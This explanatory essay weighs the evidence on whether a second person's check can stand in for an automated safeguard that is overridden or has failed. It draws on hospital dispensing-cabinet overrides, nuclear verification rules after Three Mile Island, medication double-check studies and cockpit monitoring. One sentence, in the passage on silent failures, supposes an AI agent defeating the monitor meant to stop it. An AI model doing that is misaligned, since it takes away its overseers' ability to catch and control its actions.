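# Second-person checks when an automated safeguard is bypassed

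## What a second check is and how a safeguard is bypassed

In a second-person check, one person examines another's work for errors. Hospitals, power plants, banks and software developers use these checks alongside automated safeguards, which are devices or programs that block or flag a harmful action without a person having to notice it. When staff override a safeguard or switch it off, or when it fails, the organisation often asks a second person to check the work instead. How well this replaces the safeguard depends on how many errors the second person finds.

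In some hospital wards, nurses take drugs from an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled store. If the hospital has linked the cabinet to the pharmacy's computer, a nurse cannot normally remove a drug until a pharmacist has checked the order for allergies, unsafe doses and interactions. Suppose a patient needs insulin now and no pharmacist has reviewed the order. The nurse presses override, takes out a vial, draws up a dose and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague may find a real error. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, describes a report from Pennsylvania in which a nurse used an override to take Humalog for a patient whose order was for Humulin R, a different insulin, and gave it. He recommends that hospitals require a check by another licensed provider whenever a nurse overrides the cabinet for a high-alert drug,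 meaning one that the hospital has identified as especially dangerous if a mistake is made with it. According to the website Patient Safety Solutions, one hospital had no such rule when a patient died there in 2017 after a nurse took a paralysing drug by override.

Overrides are sometimes justified, because a patient may come to harm while the pharmacist reviews the order, or a bar code may be torn or missing. They are also common. In a study of five hospitals that Grissinger cites, nurses overrode bedside bar-code scanner alerts for about one in ten of the medications they charted. Grissinger examined 583 reports of errors involving overrides, which Pennsylvania facilities filed in 2013 and 2014. Dispensing cabinets accounted for 449 of them, and most of the rest involved bar-code scanners or the software doctors and pharmacists use to enter orders. More than three quarters of the errors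 reached the patient, and two caused harm. The reports cover only errors that somebody noticed and filed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often overrides lead to errors, and they do not measure second checks. According to Grissinger, in most of the reported cases staff bypassed a warning and the hospital had nothing else in place to catch the mistake.

### What the reviewer knows

In an announced bypass, the reviewer knows that the safeguard is off. For example, a nurse tells her colleague that she took the insulin on override and that no pharmacist has seen the order. The colleague can then open the patient's record, check for allergies and work out the dose herself.

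An unannounced bypass is one that the person doing the work knows about but the reviewer does not. In another of Grissinger's reports, the pharmacy had sent oxycodone to the cabinet in place of an extended-release morphine tablet, and the nurse overrode the scanner's warning that the product was wrong. If she had then asked a colleague to confirm the dose without mentioning the warning, the colleague could reasonably have assumed that the scan had matched.

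The remaining state is silent failure, in which the safeguard is not working and no person knows. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) gives an example from plant maintenance, where staff take one of a safety system's two pumps out of service for repair. Somebody should then verify that the other pump is ready to run, because a worker may have isolated it by mistake, leaving the plant with no working pump while everyone believes it has one. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can cause the same kind of failure by defeating the monitor that is supposed to stop it.

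The distinction matters first because it affects whether anyone asks for a check. An override begins with a person's decision, so a hospital can require whoever presses the override button to fetch a colleague. That rule is useless in a silent failure, because nobody knows the safeguard has failed. A second check can help then only if staff carry it out every time, whatever they believe about the safeguard.

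Even when a bypass is announced, the second check may not catch what the safeguard would have caught. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A machine can do this as well as a person. The paper distinguishes a check from a plausibility review, in which a professional uses her own knowledge to judge whether the prescription makes sense. A pharmacist who stops a dangerous dose has done a plausibility review. If that review is bypassed and a nurse only compares the vial with the order, she won't catch a doctor's order for ten times the right dose, because the vial will match the order, even if she knows the pharmacist's review is missing.

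Even a reviewer who sees the warning may not act on it. In 13 of the 70 reports about order-entry software that Grissinger analysed, a doctor overrode an alert and the pharmacist then overrode the same type of alert on the same order.

### Kinds of second check

Staff use "double check" for procedures that have little in common. The strictest is the independent double check, in which two people verify the same item separately, neither knowing the other's result. In an example from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American medication-safety organisation, a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order, and a nurse then goes back to the order and recalculates the dose herself. In a primed check, the first person tells the second what to expect. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* (2019) gives the example of a nurse who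 holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

Power plants and laboratories try to keep the two checks independent by separating the two people in time and distance. The U.S. Department of Energy reasons that a verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, find the label and turn the valve is naturally inclined to assume that the operator got it right, even if the operator misread the label. A verifier who comes later and walks through the procedure alone will probably notice the mistake. A later check is too late for some jobs, such as installing an electrical jumper, which can shut down critical equipment at once if it is put in the wrong place. For these jobs the department prescribes "concurrent dual verification", in which both people identify the component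 independently and agree on the action, and then one performs it while the other watches. Two people can therefore check side by side without one leading the other, provided that each identifies the component before they confer.

Hospital staff often prefer to do double checks together rather than independently. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three quarters of practitioners preferred this and only a quarter thought independence was essential.

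Pfeiffer and colleagues doubt that a comparison can be fully independent. A nurse can count pills without knowing her colleague's count, but to compare a label with a prescription she must read one of them first, which gives her an expectation about the other. They would drop the term "primed check" and instead describe how each procedure limits this bias. The objection is a good one for labels, but being told the answer by a trusted colleague is a further influence that a hospital can remove, so the term is still useful.

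A co-signature is weaker evidence than any of these, since it records that a second person signed but not what that person did first. ISMP warns that some staff regard the double check as no more than a second signature or biometric scan. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies frequently count a documented second check as a completed one, whatever its independence or quality. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a blog article by the human-factors consultancy Human Reliability, gives an extreme example in an anecdote about what nurses on one ward called the goldfish check. A nurse holds up a bag of saline across the room, and her colleague can confirm only that it has no goldfish in it.

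A review after the event comes too late to stop the action. In one case from Grissinger's collection, a nurse misread a "2" in a chart comment as an order for 2 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, and obtained the drug by override. The pharmacy discovered the error the next day when it reviewed the override report. Such a review can limit the damage and expose a bad habit, but a study that counts it as a successful second check will overstate how well second checks protect patients.

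People sometimes notice errors without following a checking procedure. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Problems Associated with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* (2005) includes a case in which a nurse was drawing up diazepam, a sedative, thinking it was diltiazem, a heart drug, when a physician noticed the amber colour of the vial.

### Counting what a check catches

The detection rate of a check is the share of the errors present that it finds. The rate is specific to a procedure and a kind of error, and it can vary widely. In a simulation that ISMP lists, a second nurse found 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that prompted her to verify the patient's identity. Across the studies in ISMP's table, detection rates for second checks range from the 15% in that simulation to 100%. None of these studies compared the same check with an automated safeguard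 on and off.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 actions are wrong. The safeguard stops 18 of them, and a reviewer who catches 70% of the remaining 2 lets 0.6 through on average. With the safeguard off, all 20 reach the same reviewer, who still catches 70% and lets 6 through, ten times as many. To make up for the missing safeguard, the reviewer would have to catch 97%.

| Invented example: 20 errors in 1,000 actions | Safeguard stops | Reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
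|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on, no reviewer | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguard on, reviewer at 70% | 18 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Safeguard off, reviewer at 70% | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Safeguard off, reviewer at 90% | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Safeguard off, reviewer at 97% | 0 | 19.4 | 0.6 |

If the safeguard stops a share *s* of the errors and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the rest, the share that gets through is (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*), which here is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. With the safeguard off, the reviewer must catch at least 97% of errors to keep that share at 3%. ISMP claims that independent double checks in general can detect up to 95% of errors.

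The 97% applies where the second person was already checking everything. Many override rules require a colleague's check only when the safeguard is off. In that case, the colleague should be compared with the safeguard working alone, which lets 2 errors through, and has to catch 90% of errors to match it. If the colleague catches 70%, the ward's risk for that group of actions triples, even though a second check is in place and properly recorded.

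The example uses a fixed 70% for the reviewer, but people may look harder when they know the safeguard is off, or less hard when they share the job. It also leaves out dependence, the degree to which one person's failure makes the other's more likely. Dependence can be large when both people are reading the same confusing label.

A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, or objections to correct actions, because a reviewer who objected to everything would detect 100% of errors. Suppose the reviewer in the example wrongly questions 2% of the 980 correct actions, which is about 20 false alarms. With the safeguard on, the reviewer catches 1.4 real errors, so there are about 14 false alarms for each error found. With it off, the reviewer catches 14, and the ratio falls below 1.5 to one. A reviewer who is valuable when the safeguard is off can therefore seem like a nuisance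 when it is on, and habits formed while it is on may carry over.

Automated safeguards also raise false alarms, which is one reason people bypass them. Grissinger cites a study of primary care practices in which physicians overrode 91.2% of drug-allergy alerts. The study's physician reviewers judged that 36.5% of the alerts they examined were inappropriate.

### Three views and the test that would decide between them

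ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019) argues that an independent second check works if staff do it properly and reserve it for the most dangerous tasks. Others hold that second checks add little, and can cite a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double checking leads to fewer medication errors than single checking. A third group would limit the bypass itself. Grissinger, for example, advises hospitals to allow access to medication before a pharmacist's review only where waiting could harm the patient. These positions overlap, since even ISMP, the leading defender of the independent check, calls it "a poor substitute for system improvements".

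A direct test would compare one checker with two, with the safeguard on and with it off, using the same planted errors in all four conditions. With the safeguard off, the experimenters would tell only some checkers that it was off. The test would measure how much the second checker adds in each condition, and above all whether that contribution grows or shrinks when the safeguard is off.

None of the studies that ISMP tabulated used that full design. The closest are in a review of two-person checking outside healthcare by McMullan and colleagues (2023), which Human Reliability summarises. Two of the review's nine studies, both from aviation, found no significant difference between one person and two in noticing automation failures. In three others, from chemical manufacturing, pairs noticed fewer such failures than people working alone. Most of the nine studies were small and used students.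 The summary also needs to be treated with caution, because the consultancy wrote parts of its article with an AI system and had to remove an invented reference from an earlier version. The automation studies examined both the number of checkers and failed automation, but according to the summary, participants had to discover the failure themselves. It describes no group told beforehand that the automation was off.

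## The case that an independent second check works

### Three Mile Island and the verification rule

Early on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost the normal flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The plant had emergency pumps to replace that flow. According to the preliminary chronology in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to other plants eight days later, all three pumps were running within 30 seconds, but no water reached the steam generators because the valves beyond the pumps were closed. Operators opened the valves after about eight minutes, when the steam generators had begun to dry out. This was a silent failure, since the pumps had started as they should and nobody seems to have known at first that no water was getting through.

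The reactor partially melted down. NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls this the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health. The closed valves were only part of the cause. According to another NRC account, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened, stuck open, and let coolant escape for 2 hours and 20 minutes before anyone noticed. The relief valve would have opened even if the emergency water had been flowing. A second person who found the closed feedwater valves beforehand would have removed one failure but probably would not have prevented the accident.

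The NRC nevertheless made second checks an important part of its response. In November 1980 it published NUREG-0737, a set of requirements for reactor owners. Item I.C.6 covers how a plant verifies that staff have done operating tasks correctly, and NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) reprints its main provisions. When staff take equipment out of service, a second qualified person should verify the work, including the warning tags on valves and switches, unless this would mean significant radiation exposure. When staff return safety equipment to service, a second qualified operator should verify that every valve and switch is in the right position, unless a test of the equipment can prove it.

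Not every test can serve as the second check. The NRC warned that a routine test of a pump on a recirculation loop may not show whether all the valves in the system are set correctly. At Three Mile Island, the pumps worked but their valves were wrongly closed. In guidance for plants in one of its regions, NRC (1983) also accepted some instrument readings as the second verification. If a worker opens a valve by hand, a control room operator who sees the flow begin has verified the job. The operator is checking the valve's effect, so a confusing label on the valve cannot mislead them both.

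Plant owners complained that all this took too long and showed a lack of confidence in their operators. The NRC replied that "even the best operators will make an occasional error", and that extreme consequences justify a second check. One such error occurred at the Turkey Point plant in April 1983, while one of three emergency feedwater pumps was out of service for maintenance. An operator meant to tag closed valves on newly installed steam lines but tagged the older lines that drove the other two pumps, and the valves on those lines were closed. The same operator realised the mistake five days later. In what appears to be its account of this event, the NRC regional office wrote that nobody had verified the work and that the reactor had run at full power for the five days with no emergency feedwater.

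The regional office attached its guidance to an inspection report that contains another example. Staff at the Hatch plant in Georgia opened two hand-operated valves in the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in, and restarted the reactor two days later without closing them. No instrument monitored the valves. Ten weeks later, an operator went to open them and found that they were already open.

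The NRC concluded that adequate verification could have prevented many of the events for which it had penalised plants since 1979. For Turkey Point this is easy to believe, since a second person would only have had to see which pipe the tag was on. But the NRC picked these cases because something had gone wrong, and it did not count how often a second verifier looked and missed the fault, so the cases give no detection rate. In some of them, people looked and still missed the problem. At the Rancho Seco plant, for example, operators filled in log sheets without making sure the entries were accurate, and the reactor ran for 66 hours with a high-pressure injection pump out of service.

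Unlike a hospital's override rule, the nuclear rule can also help staff find silent failures, because I.C.6 requires a check after maintenance whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

### Random slips and misleading surroundings

A nurse calculating a dose may put the decimal point in the wrong place. ISMP calls this an endogenous error, meaning that it arises within the person from a random lapse. ISMP expects a second check to catch this kind of error because a colleague who does the same calculation from the original order will rarely make the same mistake. The two answers will differ, and the nurses will look again. For this to work, the colleague has to do the calculation herself, because if she only reads through the first nurse's working and agrees with it, there is no second answer to compare.

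An exogenous error comes from something outside the person, such as a badly designed label, a complicated task or an unclear display. The second person faces the same label or display and can easily make the same mistake. ISMP accepts that double checks are often less successful at catching these errors, even when the two people work separately.

An invented example shows how much a shared source of error can weaken a second check. Suppose one drug label in 100 is so confusing that half of all nurses misread it, and nobody misreads the other 99. A nurse working alone makes an error in 1 case in 200. If a colleague's errors were independent of hers, both would make an error in 1 case in 40,000. But the colleague reads the same label and is just as likely to misread a confusing one, so both make an error in 1 case in 400, even if they work carefully and don't confer. The second check halves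 the errors instead of reducing them two-hundredfold.

The type of error affects what a hospital should ask the colleague to do. Repeating the first person's work is enough to catch a random slip, but if a label is misleading, the colleague needs information from another source, as the control-room operator has when the flow begins. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) gives such advice for drugs that paralyse the muscles, including those used for breathing. Before anyone takes one from a cabinet, the hospital should have a way to verify that the patient is on a ventilator or about to be put on one. Looking at the patient can reveal a mistake that two people reading the vial would both miss.

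### The studies behind the 95%

ISMP's claim that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors is based on a table of five studies. These are Campbell et al. (1998), Grasha et al. (2001), Jensen et al. (2004), White et al. (2010), and *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018).

| Study, as ISMP reports it | What people checked | Share of errors found |
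|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Dispensing in a pharmacy | 95% |
| Grasha | Drug carts and sample pharmacy orders with planted errors | 95% |
| Jensen | Drugs given during anaesthesia | 58% |
| White | Patient's identity, in a simulation | 15% with a general checklist, 80% with a specific prompt |
| Douglass | Dose based on the patient's weight, in a simulation | 9% alone, 33% with a double check |
| Douglass | Choice of vial, in a simulation | 54% alone, 100% with a double check |

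All five studies measured second checks, but none tested them after automation had failed. ISMP does not report whether any of the studies also had an automated safeguard in use, such as a bar-code scanner or a dose alert. It describes the check as independent only for Campbell and Grasha, so the other figures may include pairs who worked together.

ISMP reports that the independent check in Campbell's study reduced the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. The lower figure follows from the 95% detection rate, because a check that misses one error in twenty leaves a twentieth of the original 5%. It is unclear from ISMP's entry whether anyone measured the lower rate directly. According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP's Canadian sister organisation calculated the same rate, 1 in 400. The calculation holds only if the check is equally good at finding every kind of error that reaches it, and ISMP's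 own account of misleading labels is a reason to doubt that.

Grasha's study is the better evidence of the two because researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample orders, and so knew how many there were to find. ISMP adds that neither workload nor time on shift affected the detection rate, which would matter for busy wards if it held there. But a second person may not always have done the checking. Pharmacy Times (2002), in an overview of Grasha's research, gives the 95% figure in a passage on self-monitoring and deferred verification, which seems to mean that pharmacists went back to their own work later. ISMP also cites Grasha for the value of this delayed self-check, though it holds that people are clearly better at finding other people's errors than their own.

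Grasha's group also reported that community pharmacists who checked 5,700 completed prescriptions awaiting collection found errors in 4.2% of them, or about 240. About half of these errors, affecting 2.1% of the prescriptions, could have mattered clinically if Patient Safety Solutions has interpreted the figure correctly. ISMP's wording could also mean 2.1% of the errors, which would be only five prescriptions. In a similar exercise described by Pharmacy Times (2003), pharmacists checked 15,600 prescription forms and labels and found discrepancies in 2.6%. These checks show that another look finds some of the mistakes that survive the normal dispensing process. They do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the second look also missed.

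Jensen's 58% comes from a review of drug errors in anaesthesia. ISMP reports that a second person's check was the most effective measure in the study. But reviewers can only study recorded errors, so the figure is not directly comparable with a rate based on planted errors.

White's experiment is the best evidence that the design of a check matters. Nurses gave chemotherapy in a realistic simulation, using either a checklist with a general instruction to compare the medication label with the original order or one that listed each detail to compare. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the specific list helped nurses find several kinds of error, whereas a general reminder to "think critically" had almost no effect. But the choice of list made no significant difference to how many infusion pump programming errors they found, even though ISMP names pump programming as one of the tasks for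 which an independent check may be the best protection. A second nurse may still find pump errors, since the result only means that the specific list did not help her find more.

Douglass and colleagues made the most direct comparison between one nurse and two. They randomly assigned emergency and critical-care nurses to a single or a double check while treating a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Pairs noticed the errors more often than two nurses working independently would be expected to. If each nurse had a 9% chance of noticing the dosing error, at least one of two independent nurses would notice it about 17% of the time, but ISMP reports 33% for the pairs. For the wrong vial, the same calculation gives 79%, compared with 100% in the trial. The nurses may have been more careful with a colleague present, or talking about the drug may have helped, but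 with only one trial, the difference could also be due to chance.

The same results fit poorly with ISMP's explanation of which errors a second check finds. ISMP's standard example of a random slip, which a colleague should catch, is a miscalculated dose, but the double check missed two thirds of the dosing errors. Similar packaging encourages wrong-vial errors, and the double check caught all of them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experimenters planted both errors, so neither began as a nurse's own lapse. Still, it suggests that the work needed to find an error matters as much as where the error came from. A nurse can notice a wrong vial by comparing two names, but to notice a wrong dose she has to know the patient's weight and the dosing rule, and then do the calculation.

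### ISMP's advice on overrides

ISMP applied its argument to bypassed safeguards in its 2008 guidance on automated dispensing cabinets. *Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety*, a trade article about the guidance, lists a requirement for an independent double check with another health care provider whenever staff remove a high-alert drug on override. Grissinger made a similar recommendation seven years later.

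Besides a check by a second person, ISMP wanted hospitals to restrict overrides to urgent need and to stock the cabinet with fewer concentrations and smaller quantities of each drug. Michelle Mandrack, then ISMP's director of consulting services, explained that if a nurse miscalculates a dose, the error is more likely to reach the patient when the cabinet holds enough of the drug to make up an overdose. ISMP also recommended that staff check the drug and dose against the patient's allergies and weight, which is part of the review a pharmacist would have done.

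In its 2019 article, ISMP set strict conditions on second checks generally. Hospitals should use few of them, and not for every high-alert drug, because staff with too many to do will not have time to do them properly. Hospitals should also ask what each check adds. In ISMP's example, the prescriber and the computer have already calculated a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose of some chemotherapy drugs. A nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have confirmed it. Another nurse's calculation would add very little, while nobody may be verifying whether the chemotherapy is due in this treatment cycle or on this day.

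The two people should work separately, without distractions, and from a list of named items. Experience at nuclear plants supports naming the items. After long shutdowns, some plants verified only the large valves in the main flow paths. The second person did not check the small valves because they were not on the list, and the NRC reported that small valves left in the wrong position had disabled entire safety systems.

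ISMP adds that the colleague must be willing to disagree. It lists habit, excessive trust and deference to authority among the reasons checks fail. Patient Safety Solutions notes that people also defer to a colleague known to be quick at mental arithmetic, regardless of rank, and so the calculations that most need repeating may not be repeated.

A second check should never be the only defence. ISMP prefers barriers, bar-code scanning and alerts that staff cannot dismiss. It considers a bedside scanner more reliable than a second person for confirming the patient, drug and dose. By that ranking, a hospital that has a colleague do the check when a scanner is overridden is replacing a stronger safeguard with a weaker one.

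### Applying the pharmacy figures to a bypass

The 95% figure comes from pharmacy dispensing, not from bypassed safeguards. ISMP can reasonably reply that its argument about random slips does not depend on the setting, since a nurse at the bedside is no more likely than a pharmacist to repeat a colleague's exact mistake. A second person can also be useful without being as effective as the safeguard. Once a nurse has overridden the cabinet in an emergency, the alternative may be no check at all, and in Douglass's trial a second nurse raised detection of both errors.

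That is a good argument for checking after an unavoidable override, but it does not show that the check makes the override safe. In the worked example above, a colleague called in only when the safeguard is off has to catch 90% of errors to match the safeguard working alone. The pharmacy studies and the wrong-vial result are above 90%, and the rest of ISMP's table is below it. The 33% figure for dosing errors may be the most relevant, because pharmacists check for unsafe doses and an override at the cabinet skips that review. Patient Safety Solutions, which also recommends double checks in some circumstances, estimates from the literature that they reduce medication errors by about 30%. Evidence from observation on working wards is weaker than the pharmacy figures.

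Checking an override also differs from checking a prescription in a pharmacy. A pharmacist checking a completed prescription has the order and the labelled product in front of her, and the patient is not waiting for treatment in the same room. The nurse's colleague may have to find the patient's weight and allergies, work out the dose and question a doctor's order within a minute or two. ISMP identifies lack of time as a recurring reason independent checks fail, and urgency is the main reason it accepts for an override.

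## The case that second checks add little

Many hospitals forbid nurses to give certain drugs until a colleague has checked them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, May 2026) calls for an end to this rule. Johanna Westbrook directs a research centre on health systems and safety at Macquarie University, and her group has produced much of the evidence on double-checking. She argues that the practice takes nurses away from patients without reducing errors, and that nurses should judge for themselves when a second check is needed.

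She traces the practice to the 1960s, when US hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy, which means having a backup for a critical part. She says nobody tested on wards whether it reduced errors. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, add that the principle comes from purely technical systems. A nurse may take less care if she knows a colleague will check her work, whereas a pump runs the same with or without a backup.

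The studies behind this view measured second checks in ordinary work, and none compared the same check with an automated safeguard on and with it off.

### The review of 13 studies

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviews 13 hospital studies found by searching five databases. Seven compared errors with and without a double check, and the other six measured only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and the reviewers rated only three as good quality.

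One of the three studies linked double-checking to fewer errors. Observers in a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 0.44 times as high with a double check as without one. The plausible range for this odds ratio was 0.27 to 0.72, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the double checks at random, so the doses that got one may have differed in other ways.

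The second good study was the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, in which double-checking pairs noticed the planted errors more often than nurses in the single-check group. Koyama and colleagues count this as showing no significant association, because with only 43 pairs of nurses the plausible range for the odds ratio included 1. They also point out that the double-check group gave insulin, while the single-check group gave midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may be more careful with insulin regardless of the rules. The third good study measured only adherence.

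ISMP replied that all seven comparisons found fewer errors with a double check. ISMP is right that a trial too small to reach significance is not evidence that the check fails, but some of the seven provide very weak support for double-checking. In one hospital, staff reported four errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking. In a study of 12 rural hospitals, nine of the ten errors made under double-checking reached the patient, compared with 16 of 23 under single-checking, which is hard to interpret as a benefit.

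When nurses in the rural study used bar-code scanning, only four of 12 errors reached the patient. This is a rare comparison of a second person with an automated safeguard, and it favours the scanner. But the numbers are very small, and the reviewers rated the study as poor.

The largest trial in the review dates from 1992. Nurses on three Australian wards for older patients gave 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. One ward switched from double to single checks, another switched from single to double, and the third double-checked throughout as a control. Nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when checking alone and 2.12 when double-checking. The rate was almost 30% lower with double-checking, but the difference was less than one recorded error per 1,000 doses. The counts came from charts and voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many errors with either method.

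Koyama and colleagues found "insufficient evidence" that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. This is a fair summary, but it is a weaker claim than Westbrook's, which relies more on what her group saw on one hospital's wards.

### Watching nurses in Sydney

In the study Westbrook relies on most, trained observers followed 298 nurses at a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors, so the count did not depend on nurses reporting their own mistakes.

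The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 of them, or 1%. They did a primed check for another 3,296, and the remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. Because independent checks were rare, the team grouped doses that had either kind of check and compared them with doses that had no complete double check.

| | Double check mandatory | Double check optional |
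|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses double-checked | 3,332 | 416 |
| Independent checks among these | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error, after adjustment | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Where the check was mandatory, double-checked doses had almost the same error rate as doses that were not double-checked, and the errors were no less serious. The result is less precise than the size of the study suggests, because the comparison group contained only 231 doses. The odds of an error could have been about a third lower with a double check, or about a fifth higher. Even so, a check that removed close to 95% of errors would have produced an odds ratio far below this range. The nurses on these wards, whose checks were mostly primed, did not match the results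 reported for pharmacists in the studies that ISMP cites.

The error rates look alarming because the team defined an error broadly, as any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from errors of timing. The team also measured only the errors that remained after checking, so the study gives no detection rate for the second nurse.

### When nurses chose to double-check

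Nurses could decide whether to ask for a double check on 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, and they asked for one on about a quarter. The double-checked doses had fewer and less serious errors. Most of the difference came from wrong-dose errors, which occurred 17.3 times per 100 doses with a double check and 29.0 times without.

This does not prove that the check prevented the errors, because the nurses chose which doses to check. They double-checked more often when they were not multitasking, and a nurse doing one task may make fewer mistakes anyway. Other differences would have made the check look less effective than it was. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more double checks, and nurses may also have asked for one when a dose was difficult. The team adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and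 circumstances, but could not adjust for how sure a nurse felt about a dose.

The study cannot establish that voluntary checks work and mandatory ones don't, because the plausible ranges for the two odds ratios overlap heavily and the two groups of medicines were different. Independence cannot explain the better result for voluntary checks, since only seven of the 416 were independent. If the benefit was real, it came almost entirely from primed checks, which ISMP considers inferior.

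One plausible explanation is that a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, and her colleague can concentrate on it. A nurse who announces a bypass by saying, "No pharmacist has checked this dose," could focus her colleague in a similar way. But a hospital's override rule would make her ask even when she had no doubt, as the mandatory checks did in Sydney. The study did not test whether an override check is more like a requested check or a mandatory one.

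### The time a check takes

The second nurse in Sydney spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. The team estimated that this took 133 hours of nursing time a day across the 340-bed hospital and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. In 2026, Westbrook gave higher figures, about 300 hours a day and $4.5 million a year, for a paediatric hospital giving more than 3,000 doses a day. At the rates in the earlier study, 3,000 doses would take only about 220 hours, so these totals are rough. They are still large, and nurses could spend the time watching for patients who are getting worse.

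This is mainly an argument against checking most doses, as the Sydney hospital did. If a hospital required a second check only after an override, the checks would take much less staff time in total. But the delay to each patient would remain, and the estimate of 6.4 minutes leaves out the time it takes to find a colleague. At the Michigan hospital that Konwinski and colleagues describe, finding one took 7.5 minutes on average and as long as 32. A patient whose condition justified an override may not be able to wait that long.

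### An intensive care unit that stopped

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan had run at least four projects in five years to get nurses to follow its double-check rule more closely, but medication error rates did not change appreciably. When a nurse scanned a listed drug, the computer locked until a second nurse signed. In 2019, after another medication error, the hospital asked a specialist in human factors, the study of how people interact with their work and equipment, to lead the investigation. Her team initially looked for ways to improve the check but came to question whether the hospital needed it.

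The paediatric intensive care unit then let nurses check most of these drugs alone and ask a colleague when they had a question. According to Konwinski and colleagues, errors involving the drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78% in the first year. A fuller analysis, *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* (Konwinski, Steenland and Miller, 2024), compared the periods before and after the change, covering 4,417 children and nearly 38,000 doses over 40 months. It found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. The early fall is therefore poor evidence that single-checking is safer, but the unit found no sign that it was more dangerous.

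The main weakness is that the error count came from staff reports. When the unit stopped requiring a second nurse, it lost a person who might have noticed an error and reported it, so the number of reports could stay the same while the number of errors rose. Deaths are much harder to overlook, but few medication errors are fatal. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 4% of errors in giving medication cause harm.

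The unit also kept second checks in some form. Nurses could still ask for help, and a year later, 92% said they felt encouraged to ask questions. The pilot left out chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. The study supports replacing a mandatory check with a voluntary one for most high-risk drugs in a unit like this.

### Two pilots in a cockpit

Airlines assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor, so the cockpit is a good place to see how often a second person speaks up. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedures he could see, however minor. He counted 899, and somebody corrected only 18% of them. The other pilot made 63% of those corrections, which means he or she corrected about 11% of all the deviations.

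Correction rates varied widely around the average. Crews corrected 35% of departures from procedure in operating the aircraft, such as setting a system wrongly, but only 6% of lapses in monitoring. They caught 14 of 18 errors on the panel that controls the autopilot, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots more often challenge errors that are easy to see or likely to cause trouble. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of first officers' departures, while monitoring first officers corrected 12.1% of captains' departures. The observer could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer errors or were less willing to mention them.

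These percentages are not strictly detection rates, because a pilot may notice a trivial lapse and reasonably say nothing. Dismukes and Berman cite other studies with higher figures. Observers on routine flights in one study recorded that crews caught 36% of errors, and crews in a flight simulator detected and managed 63%. The figure for the 60 flights may be lower partly because Berman recorded even the smallest deviations.

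The study measured people checking each other while the automation worked. The most common lapse was a late or missing "1,000 feet to go" call as the aircraft approached its assigned altitude. When pilots forgot the call, the autopilot still levelled the aircraft at the right altitude. If they had entered the wrong altitude, it might not have, and the missing call would then have mattered. On a normal flight, pilots can neglect the human check without seeing any consequence.

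### Badly performed checks or normal ones

ISMP objects that most of the studies in the 2019 review did not separate independent checks from primed ones. More than half also covered all kinds of medicines, while ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few very dangerous ones. On this view, researchers have judged the procedure by studying checks that did not follow it. The Sydney study cannot resolve the objection because its 36 independent checks were too few to analyse. The Sydney researchers say they could not determine whether independent checks are effective.

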